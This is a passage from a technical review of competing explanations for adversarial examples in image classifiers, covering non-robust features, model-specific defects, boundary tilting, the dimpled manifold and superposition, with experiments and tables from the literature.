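
½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²),

where I is the identity matrix, which corresponds to the ℓ2 metric, and λ falls as the budget rises. With λ = 10, the weights in the example become about 0.84 and 0.85. The boundary is then 0.77 from each centre, and accuracy drops to 86%. The classifier has become more robust by largely giving up its best predictor. The loss is not inevitable in every problem, and Ilyas and colleagues also describe data on which ordinary training learns a fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists.

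The Gaussian model makes the thesis precise, but it is weak evidence about photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a Gaussian problem in which a classifier trained against an arbitrarily strong attacker can reach perfect test accuracy, even when the attack effectively mislabels almost all the training data. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 does not produce a similar result.

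### Did visible features leak into the perturbations?

The relabelled images are supposed to connect to their new labels only through brittle features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that robust features could also connect them, even when the new labels are random. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature averages zero for both labels before the perturbation. Afterwards it averages +0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for images labelled "dog". A network could learn from this faint signal and then do well on real cats and dogs.

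To measure the leak, Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten features, taken from a robust linear model. With random targets, it scored 23.5% on the true CIFAR-10 test set. The right comparison is 63.3%, not the 88% Goh used, which is the Restricted ImageNet result. Since chance accuracy is 10%, leakage explains at least a quarter of the accuracy above chance. It may explain much more, because a deep network can use robust features that a linear model cannot. In Ilyas and colleagues' control, a new network trained on random-target images made with a robust network scored 25.2%, which also hints at leakage.

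With fixed targets, Goh's classifier scored 6.8%, which is below chance. A cat relabelled "deer" still looks like a cat, and a perturbation that moves a robust feature by 0.1 is too small to change that, so robust features lead the new network to the wrong answer. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-target dataset partly for this reason, and Goh agreed that it provides stronger evidence. The fixed-target result of 43.7% is therefore much better evidence for brittle features than the random-target result of 63.3%, though many later studies use only random targets.

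Goh's other objection concerns the definition of a non-robust feature. If a robust feature has a correlation of 0.6 with the label and a brittle feature has none, their sum, rescaled to a variance of 1, has a correlation of 0.42. But if images vary along the brittle direction with a standard deviation of only 0.1, a perturbation of length 0.5 can move this mixture by 3.5. The mixture therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though its correlation with the label comes entirely from the robust feature.

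Engstrom and colleagues accepted the point about the definition but argued that the fixed-target experiment rules out such mixtures as the explanation. If mixtures were responsible, an attack would flip only the useless part, and the new network would connect the robust part to the wrong label and fail on real images. Instead, it got 43.7% of them right. Goh also looked for more genuine examples among linear features that separate trucks from frogs. No single direction in which the data vary was both clearly useful and brittle, but a sum of many weak, brittle directions was both. A non-robust feature may therefore be more like a sum of many tiny correlations than a hidden picture of a frog.

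### Was the second network just copying the first?

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from unperturbed images with wrong labels. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, had it label all 50,000 training images, and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the correctly labeled test set.

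In a stranger version, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled an "8". A new network trained on the clothing with these labels scored 91% on real digits, though it had never seen one in training. Wallace concluded that training on the relabelled images is a case of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its answers. The labels contain information about the first network, and a second network can learn it without perturbations.

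Engstrom and colleagues replied that this is close to their own hypothesis. The experiment works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second must be learning the features the first uses, not copying its weights. If those features were quirks with no value for new photographs, the second network would inherit them and do badly on the test set. They also pointed out that Preetum Nakkiran made perturbed images whose labels match the first network's answers but from which a new network learns almost nothing useful, so agreement with the first network is not enough.

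This answers the objection that the test accuracy is an artefact, because imitating a network gives good results on new images only if that network has learned something general. But Wallace's experiments do make a network's ability to learn from these images weaker evidence that the perturbations contain brittle features. A new network can also learn ordinary visible patterns from the original network's mistakes. If the original network labels a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear against green backgrounds, a new network trained on that label can learn to associate green backgrounds with frogs. The case for brittle features again depends on the fixed targets, where the visible patterns point to the wrong class.

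### Other kinds of training

Li and colleagues asked whether brittle features are useful to networks that learn without labels. They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by matching the activations of robust and standard networks, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They then trained networks on each version in four ways:

- supervised learning, which uses the labels
- contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise altered versions of the same image
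- masked image modelling, in which the network fills in hidden patches
- diffusion, in which it removes added noise.

For each network, they trained a linear classifier on its internal activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained after the same kind of training on the original images. A feature's overall score is the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, robust features scored 0.672 and non-robust features at most 0.134, although their ratio under supervised learning alone reached 0.645.

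Perturbations also transferred poorly between kinds of training. On one CIFAR-10 network, perturbations aimed at the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while those aimed at classification lowered it to 0.8%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning rather than real features of the images.

The measurements are valuable, but calling brittle features "not real" goes too far. Ilyas and colleagues' definition requires only a correlation with the label, which these results leave intact. The comparison also puts brittle features at a disadvantage. In the non-robust images, the label is linked only to faint changes and not to the visible content. Training without labels does little to make a network represent those changes, so a classifier built on its activations will have difficulty finding them.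 Contrastive networks also have brittle features. In one test, images made from such features yielded 60% accuracy with contrastive training but only 19% with supervised training.

The brittle features a network learns from photographs depend on what it was trained to do, so its perturbations are evidence about the training task as well as the photographs. Li and colleagues refute the idea that every network will find the same brittle features.

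### Why perturbations contain information about classes

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first proof that a network can learn from perturbations. They studied a network with one hidden layer and two classes, trained for an unlimited time on images that are almost perpendicular to one another. Earlier work had shown that such a network has a flat boundary, and that the vector perpendicular to it is a weighted sum of the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted. The perturbation that moves an image most directly towards the target class is therefore

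± ε × Σ λₖ yₖ xₖ / ‖Σ λₖ yₖ xₖ‖,

where xₖ is a training image, yₖ its label and λₖ a positive weight. What looks like noise is a faint blend of the whole training set.

Suppose we train a second network on the perturbed images with their new labels. Its score for a new image is the sum of two terms. One comes from the wrongly labelled images themselves, and the other is the first network's score multiplied by a positive constant that grows with ε. If the labels are random, the contributions to the first term mostly cancel. For a new image that slightly resembles all N training images, the second term is larger by a factor of roughly √N, or about 100 for 10,000 images, so the two networks give the same answer. They can disagree on an image that closely resembles a few training images and has little in common with the rest. The proof also covers perturbations of only a few pixels and perturbations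 added to pure noise instead of photographs.

A follow-up, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), drops the strong assumption that images are almost perpendicular and allows any distribution of data. However, it requires a hidden layer so wide that the weights barely change during training. The required width grows with the square of the number of input dimensions, although about 100 units were enough in the paper's experiments with Gaussian data. The proof uses a simplified score for each network, calculated from the training images and the perturbations. If both scores for an input are far enough from zero and have the same sign, the networks classify that input the same way with high probability.

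These theorems explain how a network can learn from images that look mislabelled, but they do not show that the signal is brittle. A blend of training images can contain visible shapes as well as invisible patterns, and Kumano and colleagues say they do not consider which kind it is. In their model, training with random targets would succeed even if every useful feature were robust, which agrees with Goh's finding of leakage. For the two-class form of fixed targets, where every label is the opposite of the true one, their first paper must also assume that standard classifiers rely mainly on non-robust features, which is what the experiment is meant to show.

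### Medical images

The experiment also works on images very different from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the relabelling with random targets on five sets of small medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and CT slices, allowing an ℓ∞ change of up to 4/255. Networks trained only on the perturbed images did better than chance on all five sets. Their balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight however many images it has, was 59.2% on nine types of tissue, where guessing scores 11%, and 81.6% at detecting pneumonia, where guessing scores 50%.

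Because the targets were random, leakage could account for part of the tissue result. The pneumonia result may be stronger evidence. That task has only two classes, so if the target always differs from the true class, each class always gets the same target. Visible signs of pneumonia would then lead the new network to the wrong answer.

Mouton and colleagues also estimated how much ordinary networks gain from brittle features by comparing them with adversarially trained ones:

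| Image set and training | Unaltered images | Blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides, adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Across the five sets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points and improved results on degraded images in all but the pneumonia set. One would expect this if ordinary networks rely on predictive but fragile patterns. The evidence is indirect, though, because adversarial training changes more than the choice of features, and a network may lose accuracy simply because the training task is harder. The study used one architecture, 32-by-32-pixel images and artificial degradation.

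### From a whole dataset to a single perturbation

The fixed-target experiments show that tens of thousands of perturbations, taken together, can contain a signal that generalises to new photographs and is not explained by visible features. But an accuracy of 43.7% could result from a strong signal in some perturbations and none in others, so an analyst cannot infer from it whether the perturbation found for a particular photograph exploits a useful feature.

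The perturbations in these experiments also differ from minimal ones, because PGD used its budget of 0.5 to push each image well into the target class. Paiton and colleagues needed at most half that length to change a standard network's answer to any wrong class on nearly every image. A short step to the nearest boundary may contain much less evidence for the class on the other side.

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. They note that other causes may exist, and Engstrom and colleagues list "adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they never meant to make. The explanation fails for Nakkiran's perturbations, which fool one network even though another network learns almost nothing when trained on them.

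## View four: some perturbations exploit defects of a single trained model

Sibling networks have the same design and training data, but their decision boundaries differ slightly because training started from different random weights. On the fourth view, some perturbations work only because one network's boundary happens to bend towards an image, which is a defect specific to that model. Anyone who wants to read features from perturbations has to set these ones aside first. The usual way to find them is to try each perturbation on sibling networks.

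### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network but not its siblings. The attacked network was a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10, and Nakkiran trained ten siblings to go with it. Ordinary PGD with a target class changes the image to lower the attacked network's loss for that class. Nakkiran's version lowers a sum instead:

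L(f, x, target class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, true class),

where L is the loss, f is the attacked network and the fᵢ are the siblings. The sum is small only if the attacked network gives the target class while the siblings still give the true one. Nakkiran then tried the perturbations on a new sibling that had played no part in the search.

| Search and budget | Attacked network gives the target class | New sibling gives the target class |
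|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's version, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's version, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Nakkiran also repeated the fixed-target experiment, in which a new network trains on perturbed images labelled as the next class on the list. After training on ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations, the new network gave the true label for 23.7% of real test images. After training on the non-transferring ones, it gave the true label for 2.5% and the next class for 75.9%. The non-transferring perturbations contained nothing that helps to recognise real deer, so the network learned from the cats visible in images labelled "deer" and gave that label to cats in the test images.

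The second term in Nakkiran's sum also rewards changes that raise the siblings' confidence in the true class. Some of the failure could therefore come from training on images labeled "deer" that contain extra evidence for "cat". Crawford and colleagues also ran the experiment with random targets, where extra evidence for the true class cannot predict the new label. A network trained on those images scored 11.3%, barely above chance, so the perturbations contained almost no learnable evidence for their targets.

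These experiments prove that defects exist, even at fairly large budgets, but not that an ordinary search often finds them. Nakkiran concluded that standard PGD finds features, "but bugs are abundant as well". Engstrom and colleagues replied that the result strengthens the link between transfer and useful features. When they added Nakkiran's dataset to their plot of transfer against learnability, it fell on the existing trend line. They also argued that repairing defects would not make networks robust if they still used brittle features.

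### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin explain how a boundary can come close to the data without any gain in accuracy. Suppose a linear classifier separates two classes along one direction, and images hardly vary along a second. Turning the weight vector towards the second direction brings the boundary close to all the images, but it changes few labels because almost no images lie between the old and new boundaries. In one example, the variance is 1 along the first direction and a millionth along the second. Turning the weight vector from 9° to 81° away from the first direction changes only 0.2% of the labels, while the distance to the boundary shrinks to about a sixth.

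Overfitting can cause such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin took their images with black or white right halves and replaced 5% of them with pure noise, so the lowest possible error rate on new images was 2.5%. A linear classifier that was allowed to misclassify some training images stayed within about 3 degrees of the ideal direction. One that had to fit every training image tilted about 87 degrees away from it, and barely visible perturbations then changed its answers. It had separated the noise images using faint pixel patterns that didn't help classify new ones.

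Nakkiran produced a similar effect in a deep network using all-black and all-white images with a little pixel noise and wrong labels on 10% of the images. The pixel values are near −1 or +1, so a simple linear rule can withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer on almost all test images. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

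Neither example explains why a defect would differ between siblings, but a theorem by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* does. Suppose the training data lie in a flat subspace that leaves ℓ of the d input dimensions empty. Each training step changes a first-layer weight vector by a combination of training inputs, so the part of the vector that points into the empty dimensions keeps its random starting value. The output therefore remains sensitive to changes in those dimensions, and a perturbation whose length is roughly proportional to the output times √(d/ℓ) changes the output's sign. Siblings start from different random values, so their sensitive directions should differ. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, reduce this sensitivity.

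The proof applies to a two-layer network in which only the first layer is trained and the hidden layer has far fewer units than the data has empty dimensions. Photographs only approximately satisfy its assumption about the data. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions hold 95% of the variance, but the other directions are not empty and may contain useful brittle features.

The main weakness of the boundary tilting account is its extension from linear classifiers to deep networks, which Tanay and Griffin call a hypothesis. They found that penalising large weights prevented the tilt only when the classifier worked directly on pixel values. When a common preprocessing step first rescaled all directions to equal variance, perturbations of length about 10⁻¹⁸ changed the output of a classifier with 1.5% test error. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (Tanay, Andrews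 and Griffin, 2018) showed that deliberately tilting models' boundaries makes them more vulnerable. This means a tilt is enough to cause the problem, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces one.

A tilt is not always a defect, either. In the Gaussian example under the third view, the most accurate classifier gives the low-variance coordinate 40 times as much weight as the other because it predicts the label better. Tanay and Griffin distinguish tilts that improve accuracy from tilts that only fit the training set. The boundary near any one image can look the same in both cases, so an analyst cannot tell a defect from a brittle feature by geometry alone.

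### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe a curved boundary instead of a tilted one. They start from the common assumption that photographs lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. If the photographs are dots on a sheet of paper inside a box, the boundary moves early in training until it almost touches the whole sheet. Then it slowly forms shallow dimples, passing just under the cats and just over the dogs. The shortest way to change a cat's label is therefore straight down through the sheet, so the perturbation is tiny and doesn't look like a dog. Training is easier when the network's output changes steeply perpendicular to the sheet, because shallow dimples are then enough to separate the classes.

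On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to a ResNet-50's boundary fell quickly during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, as the account predicts. Shamir and colleagues also estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. They restricted PGD to directions along the estimated surface or perpendicular to it. Perpendicular perturbations were at most 3% longer than unrestricted ones. Perturbations along the surface were several times longer and sometimes looked meaningful, such as one that gave a plane the shorter wings of a bird.

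That difference is weaker evidence than it seems. A surface with few dimensions leaves out most of any direction, so almost every perturbation is nearly perpendicular to it. The √(d/m) formula gives the lengthening to expect if the surface were only a random subspace of the same size:

| Images | Dimensions of surface and input | Expected for a random subspace | Measured along the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
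| Handwritten digits | 16 of 784 | 7.0 times | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 128 of 3,072 | 4.9 times | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet, two classes | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.5 times | 5.7 times |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which the boundary was farther away along the surface than chance would predict. Shamir and colleagues measured the angle directly and found the same pattern. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) even found that attacks along an approximate surface succeeded more often than attacks that left it. The results are hard to compare because each depends on how the researchers approximated the surface, but they make it unlikely that leaving the surface is the whole explanation.

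Shamir and colleagues name transfer as the main open problem for their account. A sheet in a box has only two directions perpendicular to it, up and down, but a surface of photographs has thousands, and the account doesn't require two networks' decision boundaries to dimple along the same ones. The account therefore explains the perturbations that fail to transfer more easily than the many that succeed.

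### Scoring perturbations with retrained networks

Crawford and colleagues measured how common defects are. For each attacked network, they trained four siblings and averaged the siblings' class probabilities, once for the original image and once for the perturbed one. They compared the two averages with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical sets of probabilities and grows as they diverge. Siblings that are very confident produce larger distances, so the score divides by a typical value:

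score = distance between the siblings' outputs for the original and perturbed image ÷ average distance between their outputs for two unaltered images, one from the original class and one from the target class.

A score of 1 means that the perturbation changes the siblings' outputs as much as replacing a dog photograph with a cat photograph would, and a score near 0 means that their outputs hardly change. Suppose there are two classes and the siblings give the correct class a probability of 98% on every ordinary photograph. A drop to 96% then scores about 0.05, and a drop to 50% scores about 0.55. Counting only scores below 0.05 as defects is therefore strict, since many higher-scoring perturbations would also leave the siblings' answers unchanged.

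The table gives results for a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 100 steps. The last three rows count only perturbations that changed the attacked network's prediction.

| Measure | ℓ∞ budget 1/255 | ℓ∞ budget 3/255 | ℓ∞ budget 5/255 | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Score below 0.01 | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Score below 0.05 | 51.4% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
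| Score below 0.10 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |

At 1/255, about half of the successful perturbations look like defects, and at 8/255 almost none do. The network labelled 94.1% of unaltered images correctly, so perturbations at 1/255 changed its answer on about 28% of all test images, and low-scoring perturbations did so on roughly 14% of all test images. On photographs of house numbers, the share of successful perturbations scoring below 0.05 fell from 22.3% at 3/255 to 0.6% at 8/255. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the share fell at larger budgets, from 26.1% at 8/255 to 2.3% at 32/255.

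To check that the score separates two real groups, Crawford and colleagues compared ordinary perturbations with non-transferring ones made by Nakkiran's method, both with a budget of 16/255. They applied the random changes used in training to the perturbed images, mainly crops and flips, plus slight rotations and colour shifts. The network had learned to ignore such changes, so a perturbation that acts on a learned feature should survive them. Images with ordinary perturbations kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of those with non-transferring perturbations reverted to the true label.

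This is good evidence that defects made on purpose are fragile. It doesn't directly support the 51.4% figure, because the perturbations behind it are much smaller and come from an ordinary search. Repeating the test on low-scoring perturbations at 1/255 would show whether they are equally fragile.

### Sharp minima

Crawford and colleagues also plotted the loss for the target class as they moved away from individual perturbed images in two random directions. In their examples, high-scoring perturbations sat in broad basins like those around unaltered photographs, and low-scoring ones sat in narrow pits. A small change is enough to move an image out of a narrow pit, which would explain why crops and flips undo defects.

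The team then tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after the most harmful small change to them. At 1/255, a network trained this way kept 79.1% accuracy under attack, and only 9.2% of successful perturbations scored below 0.05. If its accuracy on unaltered images was also about 94%, low-scoring perturbations fell from about 14% of test images to about 1%. That drop is large enough to explain the whole rise in accuracy under attack.

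SAM apparently left brittle features as brittle as before. Crawford and colleagues searched for the shortest perturbation that fools the attacked network, following only the siblings' gradients so that the perturbation had to act on something the siblings share. Its average ℓ2 length was 0.38 for both the standard and SAM networks, and 1.61 for the adversarially trained one. SAM thus seems to remove defects without changing shared features, whereas adversarial training affects both.

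The link between sharpness and defects is still partly conjecture. The plots show how the loss changes with the input, while SAM flattens the loss with respect to the weights. Crawford and colleagues do not prove that one kind of flatness produces the other. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.85 between robustness and flatness in the weights across many adversarially trained networks. But some smooth activation functions improved flatness without clearly improving robustness.

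### Does "shared" mean "in the data"?

The score counts a perturbation that affects the sibling networks as one that changes a feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had argued that brittle features in the data lead perturbations to transfer between networks. But transfer does not prove that a perturbation changes such a feature, because networks can have the same weakness for other reasons.

Siblings train on the same images, including any wrong labels, so a perturbation that exploits accidents of that training set can transfer between them. Tanay and Griffin's overfitted linear classifier is an extreme case. Its training problem has only one solution, so retraining gives the same tilted boundary, and every perturbation transfers perfectly. The score would wrongly count these perturbations as acting on features of the data. Training the siblings on fresh images, as Szegedy and colleagues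 did with one digit network, would be a stricter test. Perturbations may also transfer because stored features interfere with each other in similar ways across siblings, which the fifth view develops.

The score can also miss real features, because it measures sharing among networks trained in one particular way. Li and colleagues found poor transfer between kinds of training, so a panel of siblings trained for another task would give lower scores to many of the same perturbations on the same photographs.

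High confidence can also hide a shared effect. Suppose the siblings give "dog" a probability of 99.99%, and a perturbation lowers it to 99.5%. The "dog" logit loses more than 40% of its lead, but the perturbation scores below 0.05. It may act on a feature that every sibling uses and be too short to take them across their own boundaries. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues found that the boundaries of different models lie close together in arbitrary directions, which suggests that few perturbations stop far short of the siblings' boundaries. But even a small gap between boundaries can exceed a change of 1/255. Lengthening each low-scoring perturbation in the same direction would help settle this, since changing a shared feature should eventually change the siblings' answers too. Crawford and colleagues do not report such a test.

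They acknowledge that defects and features probably lie on a continuous spectrum, and that the score may fail where training runs vary a lot in performance. Together with the learning experiments, the score gives a reasonable estimate of how a large set of perturbations divides between the two. For a single perturbation, a low score is a reason for caution, but it isn't conclusive.

### The shortest perturbations are the most suspect

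These results are a problem for anyone who studies features with minimal perturbations, which move an image to the nearest boundary point, because the shortest perturbations are the most likely to exploit defects. Perturbations that follow the siblings' gradients averaged 0.38, while Paiton and colleagues' search needed no more than 0.25 for nearly every image on a standard ResNet-50. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the nearest boundary point is often closer than the point an attack on shared features would reach.

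The low share of defects at 8/255 is only weak evidence that defects are rare closer to the image. PGD tends to use its whole budget, so at 8/255 it usually goes far past the nearest boundary. The same image can have a defect at a distance of 1/255 and a shared feature that changes the answer at 4/255. PGD with a large budget would then produce a perturbation with a high score, while a search for the smallest perturbation would end at the defect.

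Searches that fit one network's weights more closely seem to pick up more of that network's peculiarities, which may make their perturbations less likely to transfer. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) tested transfer between two copies of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with different random starting weights. An iterative attack fooled the attacked network more than 99% of the time, and the fast gradient sign method fooled it least often. The results suggested that methods that fooled the attacked network more often transferred less often to the other copy. All the perturbations had the same budget, so length cannot explain the pattern.

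The measured margin is still correct when a perturbation exploits a defect, because the boundary is that close for that network. But any interpretation of the perturbation's pattern becomes unreliable. An analyst can follow the averaged gradients of several sibling networks to find a direction they share, but the resulting perturbation is usually longer than the minimal one, so it no longer measures the original network's margin.

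## View five: perturbations exploit interference between stored features

On the fifth view, adversarial examples arise from how a network's layers store information. Changing one stored property of the input slightly disturbs the readings of others, and a perturbation can make many of these disturbances push the network's answer the same way.

### Superposition and interference

A layer with n units produces n numbers, called activations, which define a point in n-dimensional space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the hypothesis that a network represents each property of the input as a direction in this space, called a represented feature. If "floppy ears" has direction v, a photograph of a spaniel moves the activations along v, and later layers can compute how strongly the feature is present by taking the dot product of the activations with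 v.

The input features of the third view are properties of the data: floppy ears go with the label "dog" whether or not any network detects them. A represented feature is specific to one network, and networks can differ in how much its direction overlaps with others. Stevinson and colleagues draw a consequence that is absent from the third view: the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and brittle in a network where it overlaps with them.

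A layer with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. Superposition is the storage of more features than that, so some of their directions must overlap. The reading of feature j is then

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ·vⱼ),

where aⱼ is the feature's own activation and the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is the interference. It usually stays small because most features are absent from any one input. A ReLU unit with a negative constant added to its input can also cut off weak false readings.

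Some overlap is unavoidable in common networks. ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from a 512-dimensional feature vector, so its class directions cannot all be at right angles to one another.

### How small overlaps add up

Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it. Without superposition, the first rebuilt value depends only on the first input, with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap. An attacker can raise every input whose overlap is positive and lower every input whose overlap is negative, so that many small effects add up in the first rebuilt value.

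Suppose 400 features share 80 dimensions, with directions of length 1 spread evenly. The squares of one direction's dot products with all 400, itself included, then add up to 400/80 = 5, so its dot product with another feature's direction is typically about 0.1 in size. If an attacker may change each feature value by 0.01, changing the target feature alone moves its reading by 0.01. Changing the other 399 too adds about 399 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.4. The advantage is much smaller if the limit is on the ℓ2 length of the combined change, because the best combined change is then only √5, or about 2.2, times as effective as changing the target feature alone.

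Elhage and colleagues measured this with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. The damage more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They had to calculate the perturbations from the weights because gradient descent stalled in very sparse networks, where most ReLU units output zero.

*Toy Models of Superposition* includes the link to adversarial examples in a list of toy-model results likely to carry over to real networks, but qualifies it with "perhaps".

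### The best perturbation for a compressed classifier

Stevinson and colleagues worked out which perturbation interference favours in a simple classifier. Its inputs are amounts of evidence for k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence, so the true label is known after any perturbation. An encoder, a matrix Wₑ, compresses the inputs into m dimensions. The network then takes the dot product of the compressed point with one vector w per class to get the logits. Among perturbations of a given ℓ2 length, the one that most increases class t's logit relative to class s's is proportional to

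Wₑᵀ (wₜ − wₛ).

In the compressed layer, the difference wₜ − wₛ is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. Multiplying it by the transposed encoder, Wₑᵀ, gives a change to the inputs. Each input changes in proportion to the dot product of its direction with wₜ − wₛ.

Take five classes with one input each, and space their directions evenly around a circle in two dimensions. Assume that the encoder and the class vectors use the same directions, as they roughly did in the trained networks. To move an input from class 0 to its neighbour, class 1, the best perturbation is proportional to the last column:

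| Class | Direction | Change to its input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | −0.69 |
| 1 | 72° | +0.69 |
| 2 | 144° | +1.12 |
| 3 | 216° | 0 |
| 4 | 288° | −1.12 |

The perturbation changes classes 2 and 4 the most, although neither is involved in the switch, and those two changes account for 72% of its squared length. The difference between the vectors for classes 1 and 0 points at 126°, close to class 2's direction and nearly opposite class 4's.

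Suppose an input has evidence of 1 for class 0, 0.3 for each of classes 2 and 4, and none for the others. Adding a fifth of the changes in the table gives (0.86, 0.14, 0.52, 0, 0.08). Class 0 still has the most evidence, but its logit now ties with class 1's. This perturbation has length 0.37. If each class had its own dimension, a perturbation would need length 0.71 to reach the boundary with class 1, where the evidence for the two classes would be equal and the true label would be about to change too.

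When Stevinson and colleagues ran PGD on trained networks of this kind, the perturbations pointed in almost exactly the direction the formula predicts. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Between the actual and predicted perturbations, it averaged 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random directions.

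This agreement is weaker evidence for interference than it looks. The network is linear, so the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits, and PGD follows gradients. The same formula would hold in a linear network without superposition.

Comparisons between networks give stronger evidence. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no perturbation that changed its answer without also changing the true label, but such perturbations were easy to find when it had fewer dimensions than classes. Under perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.2, a network with eight classes in two dimensions kept 11.1% accuracy, while one with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2%, so the number of classes alone does not explain the fragility. When the team forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining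 classes did not change that class's input.

### Shared overlaps and transfer

If two networks arrange their features in the same way, the same perturbation should work on both. The arrangements can differ by a rotation, because rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change their dot products and so doesn't change the best perturbation.

Stevinson and colleagues propose that the data determine the arrangement of features. Interference is most harmful between features that often occur together, so training tends to keep those features from interfering. To test this, they varied which inputs tended to be active together and trained networks from different random starting weights. For six classes in two dimensions, they measured how well the patterns of overlap correlated between networks.

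| Inputs that occur together | Similarity of overlaps | Perturbations that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None in particular | 0.18 | 5% |
| Fixed pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbours in a ring of classes | 0.92 | 98% |

Interference can therefore produce both perturbations that transfer between networks and perturbations that fool only one network, like those the fourth view attributes to defects. When the data don't determine how the features are arranged, each training run arranges them differently. If several networks share a weakness, a transfer test doesn't show whether it comes from a brittle pattern in the photographs or from overlaps that formed in those networks as a result of training on the photographs.

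The relabelling experiments behind the third view have the same ambiguity. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a network can learn from perturbed, wrongly labelled images because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful on ordinary images. In the five-class example, the best perturbation towards class 1, averaged over the other four classes as starting points, changes class 1's own input most, by +1.25, compared with +0.39 for each of its neighbours and −1.01 for each of the other two classes. A new network trained on many such inputs could therefore learn the correct link between class 1's input and its label, although any single perturbation may change unrelated inputs more. This argument fits random targets but not fixed ones, where each target class has only one starting class and the unrelated changes do not average out.

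### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow bottleneck layer just before the class logits. For each successful perturbation, they used the input gradients to estimate how much it raised or lowered each logit. They compared these estimates with the changes predicted from the overlaps between class vectors, leaving out the original and new classes because the attack itself determines those. For example, a perturbation that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the "horse" logit and raised the "ship" logit, as predicted.

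The table shows the results for an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Overlap is the average absolute cosine between class vectors.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Overlap | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

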